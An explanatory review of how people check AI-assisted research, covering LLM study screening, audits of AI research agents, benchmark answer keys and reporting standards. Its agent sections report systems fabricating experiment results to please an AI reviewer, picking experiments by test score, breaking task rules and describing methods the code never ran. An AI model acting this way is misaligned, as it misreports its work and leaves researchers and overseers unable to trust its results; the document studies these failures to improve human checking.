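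*Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* reports how three models screened about 10,800 records for five reviews, which contained 181 eligible studies. Adding up its results gives these totals:

| Model | Irrelevant records kept | Eligible studies rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 645 | 2 (1%) |
| Llama | 850 | 5 (3%) |
| Qwen | 229 | 33 (18%) |

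Qwen made the fewest mistakes in total, but its mistakes would have done the most damage. By comparison, a single human screener misses about 13 percent of eligible studies, according to earlier research cited in *Causes of mortality in humanitarian crises requiring coordinated response*, a protocol for another review.

Overall agreement is therefore a poor test of a screening model. The same protocol requires 98 percent agreement with two people on batches of 300 abstracts before the model screens the rest. But in the five reviews above, a model that rejected every record would have agreed with people 98.3 percent of the time. A team should set its threshold on recall rather than agreement, and make sure the test set contains enough eligible studies to measure recall.

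A small random sample of rejected records can also give false reassurance. Qwen rejected about 10,400 records, of which 33 were eligible. More than half the time, a random sample of 200 of these records would include none of the 33, even though the model had wrongly rejected almost a fifth of the eligible studies.

*Effects of Second-Generation Long-Acting Injectable Antipsychotics on Brain Structure in Schizophrenia* describes such a check. Claude proposed keeping 24 records and rejecting 663. Reviewers rescreened a random 66 of the rejected records and agreed with Claude on all of them. By the rule of three, up to about 30 of the 663 rejections could still have been wrong, which is more than the 24 records Claude proposed keeping.

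It is safer to make the model reject fewer studies in the first place. For *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health*, researchers told GPT-4o to keep any study it marked "maybe". The model kept all 13 studies that people finally selected, along with 96 it should have rejected. Teams can also mix in studies they already know to be eligible and check whether the model keeps them.

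### When the model finds a study that people missed

In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026) examined 108 disagreements between models and people in six software engineering reviews. Kappa ranged from 0.52 to 0.77. The models, which included GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were inexpensive and are now old.

Some of the models' mistakes were plain misreadings. One model kept a diabetes study for a review of women in open-source software because the study mentioned open-source software for delivering insulin. Other disagreements came from vague criteria. One model rejected a study at Volvo Trucks because it did not classify the company as part of the software industry, whereas the researcher counted any company that develops software.

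Mäntylä and colleagues attributed five disagreements to human error, though one of these was doubtful. In the clearest case, two people had overlooked a study of time pressure and improvisation in a software team that both models had kept.

The disagreements exclude any errors that people share with the models, so five in 108 is not an estimate of how often people make mistakes. Anchoring may also have influenced some of the reviewers' changes, because they made them after reading the model's reasons.

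The rule for combining models can matter more than the choice of model. For one set of 445 papers, keeping any paper that either of two models accepted would have left 228, with a kappa of 0.13. Mäntylä and colleagues instead kept papers that all three models accepted, which left 43 and raised kappa to 0.77. They wanted only the most notable studies for an industry audience. In a full systematic review, requiring every model to accept a paper would be risky because one mistaken model could remove an eligible study.

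### Why checking may work better for extraction than for interpretation

In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, a model's suggestions strongly shifted people's labels towards its own. Yet the reviewers who checked Claude's extractions produced data about as accurate as those from the human-only arm. One possible explanation is that extractions can be checked against a source passage. If Claude enters 48 women and the article's table gives 42, the checker can see the mistake. Someone deciding whether a quote expresses mistrust has only the quote, the codebook and their own judgement, which a suggestion can sway.

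The experiment by Beck and colleagues supports this explanation best, because both kinds of error occurred in the same task. Workers caught most garbled figures but missed most errors that they could detect only by applying the task's rules. The explanation also fits the missed items in the Gartlehner trial, since a checker has no passage to compare when an item is omitted.

Judgements of study quality also fit the pattern, but the evidence is weaker. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues, 2026), five models answered 21 yes/no questions about how well 38 trauma studies had reported their methods. Their kappas with human experts were only 0.31 to 0.52. One question was whether a study gave group sizes for every statistical model it had tested. The language models often answered yes after finding sizes for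 only some of them, while the experts answered no.

After the researchers rewrote the checklist, kappa on the same studies rose to between 0.42 and 0.73. Part of the gain probably came from dropping four troublesome questions. The study shows that this task is harder to agree on. Because the experts and the models worked separately, it does not test whether people who see a model's answer are more likely to accept its mistakes.

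A more basic weakness in comparing Gartlehner with Schroeder is that the checker in Gartlehner's human-only arm also reviewed answers someone else had already entered. If checkers trusted a colleague's entries as readily as Claude's, anchoring would have affected both arms, and comparing them would not reveal it. Gartlehner also used trained review staff and measured accuracy, while Schroeder used crowd workers and measured movement towards the model's labels.

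A direct test would give the same reviewers both kinds of task, with and without a model's suggestions. None of these studies did that, and some comparisons of assisted and unassisted work are tiny. The one in *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*, for example, had only two participants.

Extracted values also need human judgement when they come with a source passage. ReviewPilot attaches quotes to the values it extracts and marks a value "verified" if it finds at least one of the quotes in the paper. Xue and colleagues point out that this check shows that the words exist, but not that they support the value or that the system found every relevant passage. When the researchers inspected some of the extractions for two reviews, they corrected three values in each and removed labels that the papers did not support.

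## Human checking of research done by AI agents

In a systematic review, a checker can usually compare a model's entry with a published article. An AI agent is a language model that runs code, searches the literature and chooses its own next step. It can carry out a whole investigation and write the paper. The reviewer then has to check a long series of steps, many of which don't appear in the paper.

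### Repeating the work behind a claim

Kosmos, an agent system from the company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research goal from a scientist, works for up to 12 hours and writes three or four reports. In the paper *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists whether each was supported or refuted. The experts could read the report and use the dataset, but they could not see the code or papers that the report cited as evidence. They wrote their own analysis to check statements about the data and did their own search to check statements about the literature.

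Experts who work this way are less likely to make the same mistake as the agent. In one statement, the agent reported a very strong correlation between two measurements in mouse brains. The expert who repeated the analysis found a weak correlation that could easily be due to chance, and concluded that the agent had mixed up the values for some of the mice.

| Type of statement | How the experts judged it | Supported | 95 percent interval |
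|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Repeated the analysis | 47 of 55 (85.5%) | 74 to 92% |
| Literature | Searched for evidence | 23 of 28 (82.1%) | 64 to 92% |
| Synthesis | Decided whether it followed from the report | 11 of 19 (57.9%) | 36 to 77% |
| All | | 81 of 102 (79.4%) | 71 to 86% |

The counts in the table are the only ones that fit all four published percentages, and the limits come from the Wilson interval.

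Synthesis statements, which combine findings into an explanation, did worst. In one case, one type of fat made up 31 percent of the total in cooled mice and 30 percent in warm ones, with untreated mice in between. The report presented this shift as a way for the brain to protect itself. The expert rejected the statement because such a small difference might have no effect.

The 57.9 percent figure is also generous, because the experts had to assume that the results behind each synthesis statement were correct. If each statement rested on one data analysis, and errors in analysis and reasoning were independent, only about half of the statements (0.579 × 0.855) would be sound in both respects.

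Mitchener and colleagues describe the three reports as "representative", which is their judgement of their own system. Unless they drew the reports at random from all runs, the intervals can't be applied to Kosmos's accuracy in general, because they account only for chance in which statements the experts received from these three reports. Statements in one report also share a dataset, so a single mistake can make several of them wrong. With even a small correlation within reports (ρ = 0.05), 102 statements would carry about as much information as 38 independent ones. A better design would take a few statements from each of many randomly chosen reports.

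The experts could also answer "unsure". If they were unsure because a statement was unclear, the researchers clarified the statement and asked for a definite answer. The published accuracy is therefore partly based on statements that are clearer than the ones readers of the reports would see.

Checking everything would take a very long time. An average Kosmos run involves 166 data analyses and 1,500 papers. Mitchener and colleagues assume that a scientist needs two hours for each analysis and 15 minutes for each paper, or about 700 hours (four months of work) in total. They use this figure to estimate how much work a run does, but it is also roughly how long it would take to repeat the whole run by hand. Each discovery in a report comes with about 25 claims, so if a fifth of claims are wrong, a reader has to find about five wrong claims per discovery.

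New data can provide a stronger check on important findings. Mitchener and colleagues tested a Kosmos finding about ageing neurons on another group's dataset and saw the same pattern, although the changes were smaller. They also had their own data analysis agent repeat the test several times, which shows only that the result is stable.

### Faults that a finished paper hides

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two systems that run machine learning experiments and write papers about them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They looked for four hidden faults:

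- choosing test datasets that make a method look good
- using the test data during training
- reporting only the more flattering of two measures
- running many experiments and reporting the one with the best test result

Researchers invented a task with symbols so that the models could not have seen the answers before. To detect the use of test data, they mislabeled 20 or 30 percent of the test items. A method that learned the task without using the test data could score only about 80 or 70 percent, respectively. In four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 nevertheless reported scores between 97 and 100 percent.

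The system had not used the test data in training, but Luo and colleagues found that it had run some experiments on a small part of the supplied data or on data it had generated itself, and the final papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs. A reviewer can therefore spot a problem from an impossibly good score, but needs the code to identify it.

The fourth fault, which appeared in both systems, was using test scores to choose among experiments. A test score used this way is no longer a fair estimate of performance. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments to choose from, then swapped the test results so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that experiment before the swap but chose it 49 percent of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory,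 the share rose from 1 to 10 percent.

The evidence on the other two faults was mixed. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous scores, it took 47 percent of its datasets from the easiest group, compared with 18 percent when it could not. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were. Neither system seemed to pick the more flattering measure on purpose, although The AI Scientist v2 sometimes replaced both requested measures with others.

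Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the four faults as an auditor. People supplied the correct answers, but no human auditors took the test. Half of the projects were faulty, so guessing would have been 50 percent accurate.

| What the model saw | Accuracy | Faulty projects flagged | Sound projects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 51.4% | 47.0% | 44.3% |
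| Paper, logs and code | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

The main reason for the poor result in the first row applies to people too, although these percentages don't estimate how well people would do. A paper that presents one good experiment can read the same whether the agent ran one experiment or fifty, and even an expert can't recover the other 49 from the text. Human reviewers therefore need the logs and code as well.

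It is less clear how much the logs would help human checkers. A model can read thousands of lines in seconds, while a person would have to choose where to look. The researchers also planted some of the faults by hand and edited the logs to match, so the evidence of those faults was certain to be there, whereas real logs may be incomplete.

A person would still have to confirm what such a model flags. If 10 of 100 projects were faulty, the auditor with full access would flag about 8 of them and 27 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be right.

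Many developers do not release the materials needed for this kind of audit. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* and found that 83 percent came with code, but only 38 percent came with records of the agent's steps or the random seeds needed to repeat a run.

### Developers checking their own systems

Developers have full access to the code and logs. Jr. AI Scientist, a system from the University of Tokyo, starts from a published paper and its code, tries to improve the method and writes a new paper. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) had the system write 18 papers, six for each of three published methods. They picked the best paper for each method and compared its unedited text with the code and results.

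They found no invented references and no use of test data in training. But the papers described experiments that were never run, although the instructions had forbidden making up experiments. The invented experiments were in side analyses, which a reviewer is less likely to check than the main results. One paper also described a step that existed in the code but was never used, and two reported patterns that their figures did not show.

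Automated review scores did not reveal these problems. For one of the three methods, an AI reviewer scored the chosen paper 6 out of 10, but gave 6.25 and 6.5 to other papers on the same method that contained more invented numbers and claims.

During development, an AI reviewer sometimes asked for more ablation studies, which remove one part of a method at a time to see what it contributes. The writing agent often responded by inventing the results, and the review score went up. Telling the agent not to invent data was not enough. Giving it a clear, detailed summary of the real results as well helped, but some fabrication remained. Any result that first appears after a round of feedback therefore needs checking against the original output files.

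Some errors were in the experiments themselves, and only someone who knew the field would have spotted them. One of the published methods detects images that belong to none of a set of known categories. The test code for such methods usually processes images from known categories in one set of batches and all other images in another. The agent repeatedly wrote code that adjusted each image's score using the other images in its batch. The code ran without errors, but the scores then depended partly on which kind of batch an image was in. This gave away information about the answer and produced a false improvement in the results.

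The researchers were well placed to notice this, since two of the three published methods were their own. They also had a stake in the system, although they reported its failures at length. Their check is better evidence of the kinds of error to expect than of how common those errors are, because they examined only the best papers this way and typical ones were probably worse.

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe a different problem, in which the agent drifts from the planned study. They made four attempts to produce a machine learning paper with little human help, and three failed. In one failure, the agent was supposed to combine two existing methods, but when training proved too slow, it switched to a simpler standard method and described the change as in line with current research. A reviewer who checked only that the code worked would not have noticed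 that it no longer tested the original idea.

The fourth attempt led to a paper that passed human and AI review and a code audit at Agents4Science, a conference for papers with AI authors. People had edited the drafts before submission, partly to tone down overoptimistic claims, so we can infer little from the acceptance about how reviewers would have received the unedited text.

### An audit of 75 papers

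*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader audit of five systems that each wrote 15 papers about computing problems, such as reducing the cost of moving data between cloud servers. All five used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Automated checks tested whether the reported score could be reproduced, whether the code broke the rules of the task, whether the references existed and whether the method in the paper matched the code.

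| System | Scores reproduced | Papers whose code broke the rules | References not found | Methods matching the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

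A system can do well on one check and badly on another, so no single check is enough. DeepScientist's scores were almost always reproducible, but a fifth of its references did not exist. One AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score within 3 percent of the correct one, but its method section described an algorithm that was not in the code.

Careful reading would not have exposed all of these faults. Another AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a test whose scores run from 0 to 1. The system had substituted its own measure and used it throughout, so the paper was internally consistent, but someone who knew the test would have seen the problem immediately. Several of The AI Scientist v2's papers presented a score from one version of the program as the result of another. In one case, the submitted program scored 22.79 but the paper reported 25.39, an error that could be found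 only by checking the logs.

Meng and colleagues built ScientistOne, the system that performed best. They also had to adapt the other four systems to tasks those systems were not designed for, and they warn that this explains many of The AI Scientist v2's rule violations and mismatched methods. ScientistOne's perfect reproduction record covers only 12 papers, so its true failure rate could be as high as about 22 percent.

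People reviewed every fault that the automated checks flagged in the first three columns and a sample of the judgements in the last column. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not estimate how many faults the checks missed.

They describe two such misses. In a task about arranging tables, some programs moved values between columns to get a higher score. The scoring program could not detect this because it compared only the number of rows and the number of characters. A language model checked each program for rule violations five times, and a program counted as a violation only if at least three checks flagged it. Two checks flagged one of DeepScientist's programs and one check flagged one of ScientistOne's, so the table lists zero violations for both systems. People could have estimated how common such misses were by inspecting a random sample of the papers that had passed.

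The flagged references also show why a person should look at each one. All three of AutoResearchClaw's missing references were the same entry, an informal title for a real paper. The title came from a reading list compiled by hand, so the model had not invented it.

### When the expert's answer is wrong

A reviewer who compares an agent's result with an expert's answer usually assumes that the expert is right. That assumption becomes less safe as agents improve. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 unpublished research calculations that physicists supplied with their own answers. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right when it could search the web.

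If an answer key for 50 problems contains three errors, a model that answers every problem correctly will score 94 percent. As models make fewer mistakes, errors in the key account for a larger share of their disagreements with it, so a very accurate model's error count mostly measures the quality of the key.

The questions can also be flawed. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues used an automated analysis and found two questions that didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so more than one answer was defensible. They changed the answer key to accept the alternatives that had come up. They had avoided another source of error by asking for numerical answers, which a program can compare without a language model as judge.

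Someone should redo the calculation for each disagreement, preferably without knowing which answer is the expert's and which is the model's. This won't catch errors that the expert and the model share. Such errors are unlikely to arise by accident, but they are possible here because some of the physicists had used AI tools to help solve their problems. A few of the matching answers should therefore be recalculated too.

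A correct final number doesn't prove that the reasoning was correct. Chandra and colleagues graded only the final answers. If an agent's derivation is going into a paper, a physicist has to read the derivation too.

### What a computer-checked proof leaves to people

In mathematics, a program called a proof checker can verify every logical step of a proof, so people don't have to do the most laborious part of the review. They still have to judge whether the statement the program checked is the one everyone cares about.

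If a mistake in a definition means that no object can satisfy it, any claim about "all such objects" is true. A proof checker will accept a proof of that claim, but the theorem applies to nothing. The reviewer therefore has to read the definitions and the final statement closely, even though the checker has verified the steps between them.

People checking research also need to examine its assumptions. *Axioms for physical reasoning* (Douglas, 2026) applies a proof checker to a well-known result in theoretical physics that nobody can yet derive rigorously from first principles. Douglas lists a few physical assumptions explicitly and has the computer verify that the result follows from them. Physicists who doubt the result can then concentrate on whether those assumptions are true, which the computer does not check.

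On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-produced, computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. The proof settles half of a Millennium Prize problem, but the other half, known as the mass gap, was still open in late November.

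According to Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, the fault the committee found was that the earlier human work on which the proof rests had not been properly credited. No proof checker could have found this, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who had the ideas. Finding it takes someone who knows the history of the problem.

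Few fields outside mathematics have anything as decisive as a proof checker. Even a laboratory experiment needs interpretation. Ding and colleagues cite A-Lab, a robotic laboratory whose team reported that it had made dozens of new materials. Other scientists later questioned whether it had identified the materials correctly.

### Checking as a bottleneck

If agents produce results faster than people can test them, unchecked work will pile up. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

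The survey is indirect evidence about human review. Hypotheses may be untested because scientists lack laboratory time rather than because nobody has checked the model's output, and scientists may misjudge how much time they save. Google and Google DeepMind, which develop AI, carried out the study with MIT FutureTech. Still, the result is consistent with Kosmos, where repeating a 12-hour run by hand would take months.

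Agents can do some of the checking, such as looking up references and rerunning code, which leaves people more time for questions that need judgement. Meng and colleagues divided the work this way in their audit.

### An order for reviewing an agent's work

Suppose an agent has carried out the entire protest study. It searched the literature, collected and labelled the 10,000 articles, ran the regression and wrote a paper concluding that newspapers report more protests in election years. The steps below start with the faults that are quickest to find. The data and code come before the interpretation because there is no point in interpreting a number that can't be reproduced.

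1. Check the sources. A program can look up every reference in a database, and a person can examine those it can't find. The reviewer then opens the sources behind the main argument and finds the passage that supports each claim. A real paper on election coverage may say nothing about protests.

2. Check the data. The reviewer compares the files that the code loaded with the description in the paper. There should be 10,000 articles, with 5,000 from election years, and all of them should come from the newspaper archive. If the agent used a subset for a quick trial, the final result must not come from that trial. People should also label a random sample of the articles blind, so that the team can estimate and correct the labelling errors.

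3. Check the code. Someone runs it from the beginning on a clean computer and compares the output with every number in the main tables. A second person calculates the main result from the data without looking at the agent's code. If the two results differ, they trace the difference. Someone who knows the method should also compare the code with the original plan and with the method section, because code can run perfectly and still test something else.

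4. Look for choices that the paper leaves out. The reviewer counts in the logs how many models, prompts, groupings of years and regressions the agent tried. If it ran 20 independent tests of effects that did not exist, the chance of at least one *p*-value below 0.05 would be 64 percent. The paper should report all 20, and the team should repeat the chosen analysis on articles the agent has not used. If there are no logs, the reviewer can't rule out this kind of selection and should treat the finding as a hypothesis to test on new data.

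5. Judge the interpretation. The reviewer looks at the tables and figures first and writes down what they show, then reads the agent's conclusions. This makes it easier to notice an exaggerated claim. In the protest study, a higher share of protest articles might mean that there were more protests, or that editors gave the same protests more space. The regression can't distinguish between these explanations, so the paper should not choose one without further evidence.

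6. Check the credit. The agent's own reference list can't show which earlier work is missing. A researcher in the field should search for the same idea under other names and ask where the codebook, the data and the method came from. If another team wrote the rules for deciding what counts as a protest, the paper should name that team where it describes the rules.

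## What published studies report, and what a record should contain

The value of a human check depends on details such as how the team chose the outputs and whether reviewers saw the model's answers first. Readers can usually learn these details only from the paper, but three recent audits, covering language technology, social science and health, found that papers often leave them out.

### Language technology papers

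Mei and colleagues sampled 356 papers that their screening models had picked out from conferences in 2024 and 2025. They dropped 72 that did not fit, which left 284 papers in which people had evaluated long texts written by models. They checked each paper for 20 details of the human evaluation and counted a detail as reported if the paper mentioned it at all.

The median paper gave 7 of the 20 details. Only five papers gave more than 13, and none gave all 20. Some details don't apply to every study, but Mei and colleagues would expect most papers to report 15 or 16.

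| Detail | Papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Which qualities people judged | 98% |
| How many outputs they judged | 85% |
| How many people took part | 77% |
| The instructions they received | 52% |
| How well they agreed | 46% |
| How the team settled disagreements | 30% |
| Steps to ensure good judgements | 22% |
| A standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | just under 10% |
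| A power analysis | 0% |

Studies most often used three annotators, and next most often two. The median number of outputs was 170, and the range was 10 to 23,040. A power analysis would have shown how many outputs a study needed to detect a difference of a given size. With 170 outputs, a percentage near 50 has a margin of error of ±7.5 points, so a typical study could easily miss a real 5-point difference between two systems.

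Human evaluation has also become less common in this kind of research. At EMNLP, a major conference in the field, the share of papers on long texts that included it fell from 55 percent in 2023 to 41 percent in 2025. Researchers now also use human ratings to validate LLM judges. The share of EMNLP papers in which people and LLM judges rated the same qualities rose from 4 percent in 2023 to 30 percent in 2024, then fell to 12 percent in 2025. A language model produced these three figures, and it matched human coders on only 76 percent of test papers for this question, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

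An error in the human labels matters more when the labels are used to validate a judge, because it can affect everything the judge later grades. Mei and colleagues nevertheless saw no obvious improvement in reporting among papers that used human labels this way.

### Social science papers

Desai and colleagues found similar gaps in the 27 social science papers that used an LLM to measure a concept. The papers reported no validation for 8 of the 50 measurement tasks, and 5 of those 8 supplied data for the main analysis. One paper had a model label headlines for four concepts but validated only the labels for the concept most central to its research question.

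Researchers compared the model's output with human data for 30 tasks, but some of these comparisons were weak. For six tasks, the papers did not report how well the human coders agreed. One comparison used 50 of 68,000 posts. Even if reviewers had found no errors in a random sample of 50, about 4,000 of the 68,000 labels could have been wrong.

In eight tasks, researchers instead compared the model with an older off-the-shelf tool, such as a program that counts emotional words. In six of those tasks, they had not shown that the tool worked on their own texts. If the tool is poor, agreement with it is little evidence of how well the model works.

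For 29 tasks, the papers named the concept with a word or short phrase, such as "offensive", but did not define it. The model and a reviewer could then agree by using the same everyday meaning, even though the researchers did not intend it.

Only four papers explained how the researchers turned the model's replies into data, and this step can matter as much as the labels. One team discarded data that triggered a content filter. If 1,000 of 10,000 posts were offensive and the filter blocked 500 of those, the offensive share of the remaining posts would be 5.3 percent (500 of 9,500) instead of 10 percent. Checking a sample of the remaining labels would not reveal this, because they could all be correct.

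### Health studies

Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies published up to July 2025. All but one tested ChatGPT. In each of 51 studies, all the reviewers were clinicians from the same specialty. Twenty-two studies used one or two reviewers, and another 25 used three to five.

Some of these clinicians judged whether an answer was empathetic or easy to understand, which patients may be better able to assess. Only nine studies combined clinicians with other people, such as patients or students.

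The same word could also mean different things in different studies. Yang and colleagues had to classify "usefulness" as relevance, completeness or clarity, depending on how each study defined it. Five studies did not define the qualities they scored. Rating scales ranged from 3 to 12 points, and some researchers reported that reviewers had trouble telling neighbouring scores apart. An average usefulness score of 4 in one paper therefore can't be compared with a 4 in another unless both papers define usefulness and explain what each score means.

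Health researchers also often don't report whether reviewers were blinded. In their earlier review of 142 health studies, Tam and colleagues found that 80 gave no information on whether reviewers knew if a model or a person had written the text. Another 41 reported that reviewers did not know, and 20 reported that they did.

### What an audit of reporting cannot reveal

A well-reported check can still be a poor one. Suppose two teams validate a model's protest labels. The first has reviewers accept or correct the model's labels and reports 15 details, including a kappa of 0.9. The second has reviewers label the articles without seeing the model's labels and reports six details, including a kappa of 0.7. The first team would do much better in an audit like Mei's, although its kappa may be higher because the model's labels influenced its reviewers.

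A detail may also be missing because it did not apply. The coding form used by Mei and colleagues combined "no" and "not applicable" into one answer, so a paper with one annotator counted as not reporting agreement. Among papers that reported more than one annotator, 51 percent gave an agreement figure, compared with 46 percent of all papers.

The auditors' checks of their own work also had limits. Mei and colleagues' three junior coders matched the lead authors' answers on 81 percent of yes/no questions (kappa 0.51) in a test on five papers. In the social science audit, two people each coded half the papers, and the main coder then reviewed the other's half. In the health review, one researcher extracted the data and a second checked the entries, which is assisted review.

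Coding errors could shift individual percentages, but they can't explain the main result, a median of 7 details out of 20. If a paper gave 15 details and coders misjudged 19 percent of the 20 at random, they would still have counted about 13.

### Attempts to repeat earlier evaluations

Researchers can learn more about the quality of a human evaluation by repeating it. In 2023, Anya Belz, Craig Thomson and many colleagues examined whether anyone could repeat earlier human evaluations in language technology. Their paper's title lists the obstacles: missing information, unresponsive authors and experimental flaws.

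Belz and others have also organised shared projects since 2021 in which teams repeat published evaluations. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) describes the form these projects use, the Human Evaluation Datasheet. The organisers fill in one form for the original experiment, and the team repeating it fills in another for its own version. Comparing the two forms shows whether the designs match.

The projects also exposed weaknesses in the form. An earlier version had one broad question about the type of evaluator. The current version has separate questions about whether evaluators are experts, whether they are paid, whether the researchers already knew them and whether they include any of the researchers. It also has a new question about whether the same person gives the same answer when judging an item twice.

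Even a faithful repeat of a study will rarely give the same result. Suppose reviewers prefer one system's text in 60 percent of 170 pairs, and a second team repeats the study with 170 new pairs and similar reviewers. Chance alone could move the result by 10 points, so a result of 52 percent would not contradict the first study. A reader can work this out only if both papers give the number of pairs.

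A successful repeat shows that a procedure gives stable results, but those results can still be wrong. If both teams show reviewers the model's answers first, they may both measure the same anchoring.

### Four standards for checking and reporting

Researchers can choose from several standards, depending on their field. The datasheet is for language technology. For health research, Tam and colleagues proposed a framework called QUEST in 2024. For behavioural and social science, *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) provides a 14-item checklist called GUIDE-LLM. For systematic reviews, *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out the joint position of Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental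 Evidence, all of which produce or publish such reviews.

| Standard | Who has to follow it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet, Belz and Thomson | Nobody, unless a journal or project requires it | How many outputs and reviewers are enough |
| QUEST, Tam and colleagues | Nobody, unless a journal or hospital requires it | Whether its recommended numbers suit a particular study |
| GUIDE-LLM, Feuerriegel and colleagues | Nobody, unless a journal requires it | How thorough the human check has to be |
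| Joint position, Flemyng and colleagues | Mainly authors who publish reviews with the four organisations | How much checking each step of a review needs |

The datasheet is the most detailed. It covers the systems under test, the outputs and how the researchers chose them, the evaluators, each quality they judge, and ethics. It also has fields for the exact wording of the question and the information evaluators could see, which would show whether they worked blind. Belz and Thomson recommend completing it before the experiment starts, as part of a public plan. The online form flags blank fields but doesn't check the quality of the answers, so a team that did no power analysis can enter "N/A" and finish the form.

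QUEST is more prescriptive, recommending at least 130 outputs and six evaluators for clinical uses, and 100 outputs and four evaluators for uses such as medical education. Tam and colleagues based the output numbers on the 75th percentile of sample sizes in earlier studies, so they reflect what larger studies had done rather than what a particular question requires. If 1 percent of a model's outputs contain a dangerous error, a random sample of 130 has a 27 percent chance of containing none of those outputs.

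QUEST also has evaluators compare their ratings, revise the guidelines, and repeat their training and the evaluation until they reach sufficient agreement, such as a kappa of 0.7. This can expose vague guidelines, but evaluators who rate the same outputs again may only remember what the group decided, so each round needs new outputs. The paper should report the agreement from every round. A fixed kappa threshold is also a problem for rare errors, because kappa can be low even when evaluators usually agree.

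The health review gives only weak evidence about whether researchers have adopted QUEST, because many of the teams had probably planned their work before it existed. Of the 71 studies reviewed, 33 appeared in 2025, after QUEST. Across all 71, 23 used scoring rules the researchers had written themselves, and Yang and colleagues still call for a standard framework.

Feuerriegel and colleagues developed GUIDE-LLM by polling experts in two rounds. In the second round, 80 experts voted on each item, and an item stayed only if more than two thirds wanted it. Many of the authors were also on the expert panel, which makes the vote less independent. Most items concern the model, including its exact version, its settings and the full prompt.

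In the *GUIDE-LLM* template, the item on human validation covers the number of reviewers, their roles, how independently they worked, and how the team chose the outputs and resolved disagreements. It also covers whether the team used the reviewers' feedback to improve the prompt, which matters because outputs used to improve a prompt can't provide a fair test of it. Feuerriegel and colleagues intend the checklist as a minimum for reporting, so a team could complete this item truthfully by writing that one author had skimmed the results.

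### What "human oversight" has to include

The joint position holds researchers responsible for their review, including the decision to use AI. It supports the RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis) recommendations. In its announcement of the position, *Setting the standards for responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, Cochrane says it expects researchers to report their use of AI and to make sure it does not compromise the rigour of the review. The announcement also calls for human oversight but does not explain what the person has to do.

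That could mean anything from signing off the finished paper to reading every record. In the earlier screening comparison, a person who read every study Qwen kept, but no others, would have overseen its work in some sense but missed all 33 eligible studies it rejected.

A team that promises human oversight should therefore say which outputs people will check, what they will compare those outputs with and whether they will see the model's answer first. It should also say what it will do if they find too many errors. The protest team could decide in advance to revise the prompt and check a new random sample if more than 20 of the 200 labels are wrong. Without such a rule, the team could still use the labels after people found a serious problem.

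The time people spend also indicates how thoroughly they could have checked the outputs. At 54 seconds per article, one person would need 150 hours to check all 10,000 protest labels. If a paper reported that one person had reviewed every label in an eight-hour day, that person would have had less than three seconds per article, too little to read more than a headline.

### Extra work and unchecked checklists

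Many researchers will see another form as extra work. Belz and Thomson accept that the datasheet takes time, but argue that it gets easier with practice and that the benefits far outweigh the effort. They give no figures for either claim. Mei and colleagues accept that teams developing models quickly may put speed first, but they want a basic record whenever people evaluate the results.

A harder problem is that the answers may go unchecked. Mei and colleagues point out that authors fill in conference checklists themselves and that peer reviewers rarely audit them.

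Their own paper shows how easily mistakes get into a record. Its model paragraph for reporting human evaluation, which uses their study as the example, gives 73 percent agreement on yes/no questions and a kappa of 0.25 to 0.3 on multiple-choice questions. The methods section gives 81 percent agreement and kappas of 0.52 and 0.46 for the two kinds of multiple-choice question. Both passages describe a test on five papers with 155 questions per person. A reader can't tell which figures are right, but anyone with each coder's answers could recalculate them in a few minutes.

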